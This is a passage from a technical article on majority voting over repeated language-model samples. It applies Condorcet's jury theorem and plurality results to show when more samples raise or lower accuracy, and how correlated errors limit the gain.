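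A model can be right on average without satisfying tendency to competence. In the example with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.49, the average is 0.74, but the condition fails because *θ* is 0.49 on half of the questions and 0.51 on none. Dietrich and Spiekermann consider that example artificial because its two values are not symmetric about one half. But values of *θ* measured on a real benchmark will hardly ever be exactly symmetric either, so one has to use their general definition, which compares intervals. It requires at least as many questions with *θ* between 0.6 and 0.8 as between 0.2 and 0.4, and likewise for every other pair of intervals mirrored about one half.

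### Deriving the limiting accuracy

For any number of samples, the accuracy of the vote over a set of questions is the average of M(*n*, *θ*) over those questions. As *n* grows without bound, M(*n*, *θ*) tends to 1 on each question with *θ* above one half and to 0 on each question with *θ* below it. On a question with *θ* exactly one half, it stays at one half. Averaging these limits gives

limiting accuracy = P(θ > ½) + ½ P(θ = ½),

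where P is the share of questions in the set.

In the example with six values, *θ* exceeds one half on 65% of the questions and never equals it, so the limit is 0.65. The derivation does not use the tendency to competence, so the formula for the limit holds for any model and any set of yes-or-no questions, including sets on which the vote does worse than one sample. Dietrich and Spiekermann use that premise only in the last step of their proof, to show that accuracy rises with group size.

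The value of *s* alone says little about this limit. Three models with an average accuracy of about 0.60 could have very different ones.

| θ over the questions | s | Limiting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.3 on half | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 on 21%, 0.49 on 79% | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The score does set some bounds on the limit, though. Let *a* be the share of questions with *θ* above one half. Since *θ* is at most 1 on these questions and at most one half on the others, *s* is at most *a* + ½(1 − *a*), which gives *a* ≥ 2*s* − 1. With *s* = 0.6 the limit can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and with *s* = 0.95 it is at least 0.9. If *s* is below one half, a similar argument shows that the limit cannot exceed 2*s*. The score therefore roughly determines a large vote's accuracy only when it is very high or very low.

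The improvements that most increase *s* may not increase the limit. If a better prompt raises *θ* from 0.55 to 0.95 on some question, the average accuracy rises noticeably, but a large enough vote would have been right anyway. Raising *θ* from 0.48 to 0.52 barely affects the average, but it makes a large enough vote right instead of wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann draw a similar lesson for democracies. In Condorcet's framework, more voters can make up for poorly informed ones, whereas in theirs the voters' competence limits what a group can achieve, so education and deliberation matter.

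### More than two possible answers

Most questions put to language models have more than two possible answers, so a model may be right less than half of the time and still give the correct answer more often than any other. Critics of Condorcet's theorem had pointed out that voters with many options can hardly be expected to be right more than half of the time. List and Goodin (2001) showed in *Epistemic Democracy* that they don't have to be for a plurality vote to favor the correct answer.

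In their theorem there are *k* options, one of which is correct. Each voter independently chooses option 1 with probability p₁, option 2 with probability p₂, and so on, and the option with the most votes wins. If the correct option has a higher probability than each of the others, then

1. it is more likely than any other option to win the plurality vote, whatever the number of voters;
2. the probability that it wins tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

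The proof of the first part pairs each vote count in which a wrong option wins with the count obtained by swapping that option's total with the correct option's. The correct option wins in the second count, which is more probable than the first. For example, if the correct answer has probability 0.4 and the wrong one 0.3, three wrong votes and two correct ones have a probability proportional to 0.3³ × 0.4² = 0.00432, while three correct votes and two wrong ones give 0.4³ × 0.3² = 0.00576. Summing over all such pairs gives the result. The second part follows from the law of large numbers. If the correct option has probability 0.40 and the others 0.35 and 0.25, the vote shares settle near these numbers, and the correct option is ahead once each share is less than 0.025 from its probability.

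How fast this happens depends on the gap between the two leading options. For the probabilities just given, List and Goodin calculated that the correct option is the sole winner 60.5% of the time with 51 voters and 96.5% of the time with 1,001. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, it is the sole winner only 48.9% of the time with 1,001 voters. With eleven voters the figure is 26.8%, below the 34% for a single voter, because they count a tie as a failure and about a quarter of votes that small end in a tie.

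The theorem doesn't establish that accuracy rises with each added voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that only as a conjecture.

The proof of the second part does not assume that the leading option is correct. The *modal answer* is the answer that the model is most likely to give to a question, and the probability that it wins a plurality vote tends to 1 as the number of samples grows, whether it is right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, the correct answer is modal exactly when *θ* is above one half, which is the earlier condition.

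### Two questions with the same accuracy

A model might be right with probability 0.4 on each of two questions. On the first, its wrong samples are scattered over four answers, while on the second, most of them give the same wrong answer.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Plurality vote converges to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 0.40 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | the correct answer |
| Concentrated errors | 0.40 | 0.45 for one, 0.15 spread over several others | the wrong answer |

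Each question adds 0.4 to the sum used to compute *s*, and a record of right and wrong samples would look the same for both questions. So with many possible answers, *θ* alone no longer determines which answer the vote ends up choosing. That also depends on how the wrong samples divide among the wrong answers.

The vote also settles faster on the first question, where it is correct about 95% of the time with 41 samples. On the second, the wrong answer leads by a probability of only 0.05, and it takes roughly 900 samples before it gets more votes than the correct one 95% of the time. Aksu bounds the error when the correct answer leads. If there are *M* possible answers and the correct one is more probable than each rival by at least *d*, a vote over *n* samples fails with probability at most (M − 1) exp(−nd²/2). For the first question, with *M* = 5 and *d* = 0.25, this guarantees 95% accuracy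 from 141 samples on, more than three times the number the vote needs.

Wang, Wei and colleagues conjecture that wrong lines of reasoning seldom reach the same final answer, which would make most questions like the first one in the table. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the leading wrong answer accounts for 65–87% of errors, which is closer to the second question, where it accounts for 75%. But they measured this on questions where a wrong answer had already won, and a wrong answer usually has to be popular to win. Their result therefore doesn't show how errors spread on questions the model gets right, so it is compatible with the conjecture.

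If *θ* is above one half, no wrong answer can be as likely as the correct one, so the vote converges to the correct answer. If *θ* is below 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of possible answers, at least one wrong answer must be more likely than the correct one, so the vote converges to a wrong answer. Between these values, the result depends on how the errors are spread among the wrong answers. List and Goodin note that a *θ* just above 1/*k* is enough for the vote to converge to the correct answer when errors are spread evenly. For a multiple-choice question with four options, the uncertain range is from 0.25 to 0.5. When the answer can be any number, 1/*k* is practically zero, so almost the whole range below one half is uncertain.

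The limiting accuracy for questions with many answers is the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most probable one. If the correct answer ties for the highest probability, the question counts as one half when two answers tie and one third when three do. The lower bound 2*s* − 1 still applies, since a *θ* above one half always makes the correct answer the most probable, but the upper bound 2*s* does not. List and Goodin's calculations include a case with four options that have probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. If a model had these probabilities on every question, with the correct answer always at 0.26, it would score 26% on a benchmark, yet the accuracy of its vote would converge to 100%. Convergence would be so slow that with 1,001 voters the correct option would still be the sole winner only 47.6% of the time.

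The modal answer also depends on which answers count as the same. Suppose a model writes the correct answer as "1/2" with probability 0.22 and as "0.5" with probability 0.18, and gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.3. If the program counting votes treats the two forms as equal, the correct answer is modal, with probability 0.4. If it compares only the text, the wrong answer is modal, and with enough samples the vote will almost always be wrong.

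## Why adding samples can raise, leave or lower accuracy

With enough samples, the vote on each question settles on the model's most probable answer. The effect of two extra votes on a single question's accuracy determines how overall accuracy changes before then, and how close it is to its limit after a few dozen or a few hundred samples.

### The effect of two more votes on one question

On a yes-or-no question, two more votes change the outcome only by overturning a lead of one vote, as with Condorcet's jurors. If 2*m* − 1 samples have already voted, the probabilities that the new pair turns a wrong verdict right and a right verdict wrong are

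C(2m − 1, m) θᵐ⁺¹(1 − θ)ᵐ and C(2m − 1, m) θᵐ(1 − θ)ᵐ⁺¹.

The difference between them is the change in accuracy on going from 2*m* − 1 to 2*m* + 1 votes:

(2θ − 1) · C(2m − 1, m) · θᵐ(1 − θ)ᵐ.

This is the formula from Condorcet's theorem with *m* shifted by one. At *θ* = 0.8 the first three steps add 9.6, 4.6 and 2.5 percentage points. At *θ* = 0.45 they subtract 2.5, 1.8 and 1.5 points. The sign of the change depends only on whether *θ* is above or below one half, so accuracy on a question never rises at one step and falls at a later one.

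Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, added up all the steps. When *θ* is above one half, they sum to exactly 1 − *θ*, which carries the accuracy on that question from *θ* to 1. By symmetry, the steps sum to −*θ* when *θ* is below one half. A very large vote therefore recovers every error that the model makes on questions it usually gets right, and loses every correct answer on questions it usually gets wrong. Over a whole set of yes-or-no questions,

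limiting accuracy − s = (average of 1 − θ where θ > ½) − (average of θ where θ < ½),

where each average divides by the number of questions in the whole set, and questions at exactly one half contribute nothing. Voting pays in the limit if the model makes more occasional mistakes on its good questions than it has lucky successes on its bad ones.

### Four sets of questions

A vote's accuracy on a benchmark is the average of these curves, some rising and some falling. Three of the sets in the table have the same single-sample accuracy, *s* = 0.70.

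| θ over the questions | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on 80%, 0.3 on 20% | 0.700 | 0.760 | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| 1 on 70%, 0 on 30% | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 1 on half, 0.4 on half | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.623 | 0.510 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on half, 0.45 on half | 0.625 | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.578 | 0.50 |

If *θ* is 0.8 on 80% of questions and 0.3 on the other 20%, a large vote corrects errors worth 16 points (20% of 80%) and loses correct answers worth 6 points (30% of 20%), so accuracy rises ten points, from 0.70 to 0.80. At 13 votes accuracy is slightly above that limit, at 0.807, because the vote is already right on nearly all the questions at 0.8 and still right on about 6% of those at 0.3. It loses that 6% as more votes are added.

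If every *θ* is 0 or 1, the samples on each question are all right or all wrong, so voting changes nothing. If the model is always right on half of the questions and right 40% of the time on the others, voting leaves the first half unchanged and lowers accuracy on the second, so overall accuracy falls from 70% toward 50% as samples are added.

If one sample is correct with probability 0.8 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half, majority-vote accuracy rises from 0.625 with one vote to a peak of 0.6795 with nine. It then falls to 0.678 with eleven votes and toward 0.50 as more are added. Voting eventually adds 20 percentage points on each question at 0.8 and removes 45 on each question at 0.45, but the gains come much sooner. At 0.8, the majority is right more than 95% of the time with seven votes, while at 0.45 it takes about 270 votes for the majority to be wrong 95% of the time.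 From nine votes to eleven, accuracy rises by only 0.8 points on a question at 0.8 and falls by 1.2 points on a question at 0.45.

Questions with *θ* near one half settle last because their steps shrink most slowly. The ratio of each step to the one before it approaches 4*θ*(1 − *θ*) as votes accumulate. That is 0.64 at *θ* = 0.8 and 0.84 at 0.3, but 0.99 at 0.45. After a few dozen votes, almost all the movement in a benchmark's accuracy comes from questions close to one half. If more of them lie just below it than just above, later votes lower accuracy, even if early votes raised it.

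Accuracy can also fall before it rises. If each sample is correct with probability 0.55 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the other half, accuracy starts at 0.375, falls to about 0.32 at nine votes and then rises toward 0.50. Someone who tried only three and five votes on such a set would wrongly conclude that voting can only lower accuracy.

### The rise and fall measured in 2024

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, sampled GPT-3.5 repeatedly on multiple-choice questions and averaged their results over 1,000 runs. On high-school physics questions from the benchmark MMLU, the accuracy of the vote first rose with the number of calls and then fell. They explained this by splitting the questions into easy ones, which a vote over unlimited samples gets right, and hard ones, which it gets wrong. More calls raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered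 it on the hard ones. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but this explanation doesn't depend on the model.

They also worked out where the peak lies for a set of yes-or-no questions with only two values of *θ*. Let a share *α* of the questions have *θ* = p₁, above one half, and the rest *θ* = p₂, below it. A further pair of votes raises average accuracy as long as

α(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]ᵐ > (1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]ᵐ,

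since the binomial coefficient is the same on both sides. Setting the two sides equal and solving for 2*m* gives their formula for the best number of votes, which is correct up to rounding:

K* = 2 log[(α/(1 − α)) · (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)] / log[p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the set with half its questions at 0.8 and half at 0.45, this value is 8.2, and the best odd number of samples is nine. For the set with 80% of its questions at 0.8 and 20% at 0.3, it is 13.2, and the best odd number is 13.

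Chen and colleagues also state a theorem about which question sets produce which shape of accuracy curve, but its conditions cannot be right as printed. They imply that accuracy rises steadily for the set with half its questions at 0.8 and half at 0.45, although the majority vote ends up wrong on the 0.45 half. The inequality above gives the correct cases. If the hard questions are nearer to one half than the easy ones (p₁ + p₂ > 1), accuracy eventually falls, whether or not it rises first. If the easy questions are nearer, accuracy eventually rises, perhaps after an initial dip.

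Estimating the peak requires questions with known answers, because *θ* is the probability of being correct. The best number of votes for one set of questions also may not be the best for another. Chen and colleagues therefore fit a curve to a small labeled sample of the task and use the curve to choose the number of model calls.

### When wrong answers scatter

Mathematics problems have many possible answers, so the correct one can lead with less than half of the samples, as long as it has more than the most common wrong answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) offers a simple model of this. It assumes that the language model never answers some questions correctly (*θ* = 0) and that *θ* varies smoothly over the others. It also assumes that the wrong samples always divide among the wrong answers in the same proportions.

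Suppose the most popular wrong answer takes a share *c* of the wrong samples. Its probability is then (1 − *θ*)*c*, and the correct answer is ahead of it if

θ > c/(1 + c).

With two possible answers, *c* is 1 and the threshold for *θ* is one half. The threshold falls to 0.43 if the leading wrong answer accounts for three quarters of the errors, and to about 0.09 if it accounts for a tenth of them. Voting can therefore work very well on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

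Bay and Yearick measured this on the log whose sessions they had compared, which has 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B on each of 500 MATH problems. They graded the samples with a program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The plurality vote's accuracy rose to 45% by about 64 samples and changed little after that.

The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. If the vote required a majority, its accuracy would settle at about 20% as samples were added, below that of a single sample. Most samples are therefore wrong on more than half of the problems that the plurality vote gets right, so the wrong answers to those problems must be scattered. Bay and Yearick also computed an effective number of answers for each problem, 1/Σp², where p is each answer's share of the samples. Ten equally common answers give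 10, and one dominant answer gives a number close to 1. The median over the 500 problems was about 13.

*Coverage*, the share of problems on which at least one sample is right, was 88% with 256 samples, and it grows with every extra sample. On a problem with *θ* = 0.01, for example, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 samples is right, but a plurality vote would almost never pick that answer. Coverage becomes accuracy only if something other than the vote can identify the correct answer, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker. Bay and Yearick call the difference between coverage and accuracy, 43 percentage points here, the identifiability gap.

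Even coverage was lower than one might expect from the average accuracy. If *θ* were 0.27 on every problem, twenty samples would include a correct one 99.8% of the time. But 12% of the problems in the log had no correct sample after 256 attempts, because *θ* is zero or very small on them.

They repeated the analysis on older and much larger logs from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), for which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama-3 models. That paper reported that majority voting stopped improving beyond several hundred samples, but gave no mechanism. The table compares the results on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with those on MATH.

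| Model and problems | One sample | Plurality vote | At least one correct sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH (256 samples) | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K (10,000 samples) | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K (10,000 samples) | 93% | 97% | 100% |

Voting helps in all three rows. On GSM8K, it cuts the error rate of the 8-billion-parameter model from 23% to 13% and that of the larger model from 7% to 3%. On about an eighth of the problems, at least one of the smaller model's samples is correct but the vote returns a wrong answer. The logs also contain samples on MATH problems, but Bay and Yearick report no vote for those because their program for this log could read only numbers, and many of the answers are algebraic expressions.

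*When More Sampling Hurts* states in its abstract that extra samples "can even make the answer worse". This is true of every problem where the model's most likely answer is wrong. But the paper's average accuracy curves rise and then flatten. When there are many possible answers and the errors are scattered among them, voting helps on more problems than it hurts.

### When the curve is flat and when the vote is settled

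*When More Sampling Hurts* recommends choosing an answer using a number of samples on the order of the effective number of answers. This is questionable, because the number of samples needed depends on how far the most likely answer is ahead of the next one. Two answers with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 have an effective number of about 2, but it takes thousands of samples to tell reliably which is more likely.

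*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) bounds the chance that a vote misses the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct. This chance shrinks faster as samples are added when the gap between the two most likely answers is wider. The bound is much like Aksu's, which applies when the correct answer is the most likely one.

Average accuracy on a benchmark can stay flat as samples are added, even while the majority votes on individual questions are still changing. After *n* samples on a yes-or-no question, the share of correct votes typically differs from *θ* by up to 0.5/√*n*, which is 0.063 for 64 samples and 0.031 for 256. When *θ* is within that distance of one half, the majority vote still often differs from one run to the next. If *θ* is above one half for about as many of these questions as it is below, more samples raise accuracy on some and lower it on others by similar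 amounts, so the average stays about the same. Halving the width of this band around one half takes four times as many samples.

So 64 samples may be enough to estimate the vote's accuracy on a benchmark, but too few to keep chance from deciding the winning answer on some problems. A developer who wants the same answer every time should check how far ahead the top answer is on each problem, and can stop sampling early where the lead is large.

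### Spreading the answers out

One way to get more from extra samples is to vary them, with a higher temperature or several versions of the prompt. Variety helps majority voting differently from best-of-*N*, which counts a question as solved if any of *N* samples is right. According to *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), any probability on the correct answer helps best-of-*N*, while voting needs that answer to be the single most likely one.

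For example, suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and the correct one with probability 0.3. If varying the prompts lowers the wrong answer to 0.3 and raises the correct one to 0.35, a large vote switches from almost always wrong to almost always right. If the correct answer instead starts at 0.4 and the wrong one at 0.35, and varying the prompts lowers the correct answer to 0.3 while the wrong one stays at 0.35, a large vote switches from right to wrong. The answers become more varied in both cases. Whether that helps depends on which answers lose probability, and variety alone does not determine this.

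### Yes-or-no questions on which voting failed

When a question has only two possible answers, all errors fall on the same wrong answer, so voting can raise accuracy only if *θ* is above one half. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used two-answer questions in most of their experiments because this makes vote shares easy to define. They also consider this the most favorable case for voting, but the threshold c/(1 + c) suggests otherwise, because it is highest when only one wrong answer is possible.

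Their five open models had between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. The expert questions were the 35 in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with a plain yes-or-no answer. There were also 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 common-sense questions from Com2Sense and 100 forecasts. The direct-answer prompts requested only the verdict, "just YES or NO" or the equivalent with true and false. The table gives the accuracy of a single sample, then that of a majority vote over 25 samples, both in percent and at temperature 1.0. Brackets show the 95% interval for the vote.

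| Model | HLE | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 → 28.7 (14–43) | 61.1 → 61.0 (51–70) | not reported | 52.6 → 53.8 (44–63) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 → 11.7 (3–23) | 74.0 → 79.9 (72–88) | 62.5 → 38.9 (29–49) | 50.1 → 49.3 (39–59) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 → 8.7 (0–17) | 80.1 → 80.0 (72–87) | 65.0 → 41.2 (31–51) | 49.3 → 45.4 (35–55) |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 → 25.1 (11–40) | 74.8 → 77.0 (68–85) | 51.7 → 28.3 (20–37) | 49.8 → 50.0 (40–60) |
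| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 → 20.2 (9–34) | 69.9 → 69.9 (61–78) | 75.6 → 77.1 (69–85) | 51.8 → 52.1 (42–61) |

Accuracy fell by more than 23 points in three comparisons on Com2Sense and changed by between −3.9 and +5.9 points in the other 16. These results show no consistent gain, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude, but the question sets are too small to rule out a modest one. When an interval reaches ten points either way, a three-point improvement cannot be distinguished from none. The largest gain, 5.9 points for GPT-OSS-20B on BoolQ, could be real or due to chance. On HLE, the vote's accuracy changes by 2.9 points for each question whose majority answer switches between right and wrong.

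The intervals for the single-sample averages, which the table omits, are much narrower, at about one or two points either way. That is about the width one would get by treating every answer as a separate observation. These intervals describe the models' accuracy on these questions well, but are little help in predicting how the models would do on a different hundred questions.

The small changes outside Com2Sense have two possible explanations. The models may answer nearly every question the same way each time, so that *θ* is close to 0 or 1, as in the set with 70% at 1 and 30% at 0. Or gains on some questions may cancel losses on others. The first explanation is plausible because the prompts ask for one-word answers, which have far fewer chances to diverge than a page of arithmetic, although some of these models may reason at length before answering. The number of correct samples out of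 25 on each question would distinguish the two explanations, but average accuracies cannot.

The losses on Com2Sense are too large for voting alone to explain. With 25 independent samples per question and an average accuracy of 62.5%, a majority vote has an expected accuracy of at least 46%. That minimum occurs if the model is always right on about 42% of the questions and has *θ* near 0.36 on the others. GPT-OSS-20B's vote scored 38.9%. GPT-OSS-120B's vote scored 41.2%, below its expected minimum of 49%. Random variation on 100 questions is unlikely to explain these gaps. The three losses are also almost identical, between 23.4 and 23.8 points, even though the models differ in size and come from two developers.

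A difference in how the two figures were computed is a more likely cause. The interval around the single-sample average on Com2Sense is as narrow as about 10,000 separate answers would make it, but 25 samples on each of 100 questions give only 2,500. The average may therefore include answers to other prompts, such as those that also asked for a confidence score. The program also excluded from the vote any answers it could not read, and it broke ties in favor of "false". Until someone explains the discrepancy, these three results are weak evidence that voting lowers accuracy. The increment formula is a stronger reason to think that it can.

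The 5.7% figure on the expert questions corresponds to two correct answers out of 35. It is lower than any single model's majority vote in the table and probably comes from pooling all five models. No model's average accuracy on these questions exceeds 28.2%, so in the limit of many samples, no vote over one model's samples could be right on more than about 56% of the questions.

The gains on GSM8K above came from counting votes without a verifier, and the correct answers were used only for scoring. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that aggregation works in mathematics because a verifier can filter out wrong answers, not because agreement indicates truth. Verifiers do help, but in the same paper's experiments on mathematics, the most common answer was often right. On MATH it was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of the problems, depending on the model. On the harder AIME problems it was wrong on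 3.9% to 75.8%, and the leading wrong answer made up 20–63% of the errors, a smaller share than on MATH.

### Yes-or-no questions on which voting helped

In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) found accuracy gains on two-answer questions with much larger samples. The tasks were judging whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The models were small and open: Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

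In two settings, Liu fixed the procedure on development data and then tested it on 1,024 fresh examples. With Llama at temperature 2 on longer QQP pairs, three votes were 3.22 percentage points more accurate than one (95% interval 1.70 to 4.75). With Phi at temperature 2 on QNLI, the gain was 4.65 points (95% interval 3.38 to 5.93). In the Phi setting, the software picked a new wording of the question for every call, so the calls on an example were still independent, but *θ* there means the average accuracy over the wordings.

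In other settings, voting could add almost nothing to accuracy. Qwen was the most accurate model with a single call on both tasks, but five votes improved it by at most 0.17 points on QNLI and 0.04 on QQP. By the increment formula, the gain from one vote to three is the average of *θ*(1 − *θ*)(2*θ* − 1) over the questions. The last factor is at most 1, so the gain cannot exceed the average of *θ*(1 − *θ*), which is half the rate at which two samples on the same question disagree. Qwen's calls at temperature 0.2 on QNLI disagreed on about 0.6% of the examples, so going from one vote to three could change accuracy by roughly 0.3 points at most. After allowing for sampling error, Liu put the upper limit at 0.46 points for three votes and 0.47 for five.

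Disagreement between samples makes gains possible but does not guarantee them, since questions the model answers correctly with probability 0.4 produce as much disagreement as questions at 0.6. Liu also gives a sufficient condition for a gain, which requires asking every question in a labeled set twice. If the number of questions with exactly one right answer is more than twice the number with two wrong answers, three votes beat one on any set of questions that could have produced these counts. For example, if both answers are right on 70 questions out of 100, one is right on 21, and both are wrong on 9, the condition holds because 21 is more than twice 9. With so few questions, one would also have to allow for chance, as Liu does for the real data. Based on two calls for each of 6,144 examples, the guaranteed gains in the two settings above were at least 0.70 and 0.72 points, well below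 the gains measured with the third calls.

Two samples per question can show whether a third is worth drawing, but they reveal much less about the accuracy of a very large vote. Suppose *θ* = 0.49 on every question in one set and *θ* = 0.51 on every question in another. The two sets have nearly the same average accuracy and rate of disagreement, and the accuracy of a three-sample vote differs between them by only three percentage points. Yet a very large vote is almost always wrong on the first set and almost always right on the second.

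Temperature affected the gains as the formula suggests. On the same QQP examples, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 lowered single-call accuracy but raised the five-vote gain from −0.06 to +2.57 points. A larger gain doesn't mean a more accurate vote, because part of it only makes up for the lower single-call accuracy.

Voting can change which of two models is more accurate. On QNLI, Phi at temperature 2.0 trailed Llama at temperature 0.2 by 0.86 points with one call but led it by 1.04 points after five votes. A benchmark that ranks models by one sample per question can therefore pick the wrong model for a system that takes a vote. None of the experiments in this section used the strongest commercial models of 2026, whose high single-sample scores would leave less room for voting to help. At *s* = 0.97, voting could add at most three points.

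## What a correlation coefficient says about a majority vote

People who warn about correlated errors usually cite a single number, *ρ*, the correlation between the correctness of two votes. For samples from one model on a fixed question, *ρ* is zero or very close to it. When the question is drawn at random, *ρ* measures how much *θ* varies from question to question, and it can be large.

### Deriving the correlation from θ

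Count a right vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. On a question with accuracy *θ*, two samples are both right with probability *θ*², because the draws are independent. Over questions drawn at random, the probability that both are right is the average of *θ*², while each alone is right with probability *s*. Independent votes would both be right with probability *s*². The difference is the covariance of the two votes, and it equals the variance of *θ*:

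(average of θ²) − s² = Var(θ).

A single vote has variance s(1 − s). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s)).

Suppose again that *θ* is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half. Then *s* is 0.6, *θ* differs from *s* by 0.3 on every question, and *ρ* = 0.3²/(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. This equals the difference between the two probabilities found earlier that the second sample is right, which were 0.75 when the first is right and 0.375 when the first is wrong. If *θ* is the same on every question, *ρ* is 0. If *θ* is 0 on some questions and 1 on the rest, *ρ* is 1.

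Two samples per question are enough to estimate *ρ*. The expected share of questions on which exactly one sample is right is 2s(1 − s)(1 − ρ), where *s* is the model's average accuracy. If a model scores 70% and exactly one sample is right on 30% of the questions, the estimate of *ρ* is 1 − 0.30/0.42, or about 0.29.

### The effective number of votes

The share of correct votes among *n* samples on a random question varies for two reasons. The questions differ in *θ*, which contributes ρs(1 − s), and on each question the share strays from *θ* by chance, which contributes s(1 − s)(1 − ρ)/n on average. Together they give

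Var(share) = s(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

With *n* independent votes the variance would be s(1 − s)/n. The correlated votes therefore have the variance of a smaller number of independent ones, the *effective number of votes*:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Leslie Kish introduced this correction in his 1965 textbook on survey sampling. People in one household tend to resemble each other, so interviewing four of them gives less information about a city than interviewing four people from different households. *When More Sampling Hurts* applies the correction to language models, where each question corresponds to a household and the samples for that question correspond to its members.

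As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it.

| Samples per question | Effective votes, ρ = 0.1 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.46 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.50 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 |

These numbers describe how precisely samples estimate a model's average accuracy. Suppose *s* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.4, and a benchmark has 500 questions drawn from a larger population. The standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 2.0 percentage points with one sample per question and 1.3 points with 256. Those 128,000 answers estimate accuracy on the population as precisely as one answer to each of about 1,240 different questions would, so adding questions is a better way to get a more precise score than adding samples.

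Bay and Yearick found correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in older logs with 10,000 samples per problem, and concluded that 10,000 samples of one problem are equivalent to about two independent samples. This holds only if the benchmark's questions are treated as a sample from a larger population. For accuracy on the 500 questions themselves, differences between questions add no error. The standard error with 256 samples per question is about 0.1 points, and it keeps shrinking as samples are added.

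### Two sets of questions with the same correlation

Bay and Yearick warn against putting the effective number into Condorcet's formula, as if a large vote with *ρ* = 0.107 were a jury of nine. They limit the formula to estimating accuracy. Two sets of yes-or-no questions show why.

On the first set, *θ* is 0.85 on half of the questions and 0.55 on the other half. On the second, it is 0.775 on 80% of the questions and 0.40 on the other 20%. Both sets have an average accuracy of 0.70. The variance of *θ* is 0.15² = 0.0225 on the first set and 0.8 × 0.075² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.0225 on the second, so *ρ* is 0.0225/0.21 ≈ 0.107 on both. The two sets therefore have the same effective number of votes at each *n*, with a ceiling of 9.3, but the accuracy of the majority vote differs between them.

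| θ over the questions | ρ | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 on half, 0.55 on half | 0.107 | 0.700 | 0.757 | 0.815 | 0.922 | 1.00 |
| 0.775 on 80%, 0.40 on 20% | 0.107 | 0.700 | 0.767 | 0.833 | 0.804 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 on every question | 0 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

As the number of samples grows, the majority vote's accuracy approaches 100% on the first set, where every question has *θ* above one half, and 80% on the second, where only 80% of questions do. Nine independent voters with an accuracy of 0.7 would reach 0.90, which differs from both limits.

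*ρ* depends on how far *θ* typically lies from its average, and the limit depends on how many questions have *θ* below one half. In the first set, *θ* varies by 0.15 in each direction but never crosses one half. In the second, four fifths of the variance comes from the questions with *θ* = 0.40, and in the limit the majority vote gets all of those wrong.

Even a vote of three depends on more than *ρ*. Its average accuracy is

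M(3, s) − 3(2s − 1)Var(θ) − 2T,

where T is the average of (θ − s)³. The middle term is the same for both sets. T is zero on the first set, because its two values are symmetric about 0.70, and −0.005 on the second, which is why the second set is one point ahead at three votes. A measurement of pairs of votes cannot reveal T.

Bay and Yearick also approximate the limit by assuming that *θ* follows a bell curve with mean *s* and variance ρs(1 − s). This gives about 0.91 for both sets. The approximation works better for the small Llama model whose public log they analysed. With *s* at 0.27 and *ρ* at 0.40, it predicts that *θ* exceeds one half on 21% of the problems, and they measured 20%. Its accuracy depends on how well the bell curve fits *θ*, which can't be determined from *s* and *ρ* alone.

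### Juries with a given pairwise correlation

Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considers juries in which every member is right with the same probability *p* and every pair of votes has the same correlation. With three or more jurors, these two numbers usually don't determine the probability of each pattern of votes. For three jurors with *p* = 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2, he calculates that the majority's accuracy can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, compared with 0.844 if the votes were independent. The majority can therefore be less accurate than a single juror.

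To get one answer, one has to assume something about larger groups of votes. Kaniovski proves two theorems that differ only in this assumption.

In his first theorem, votes are correlated in pairs, but there is no further correlation among three or more. For odd *n* the majority's accuracy is then

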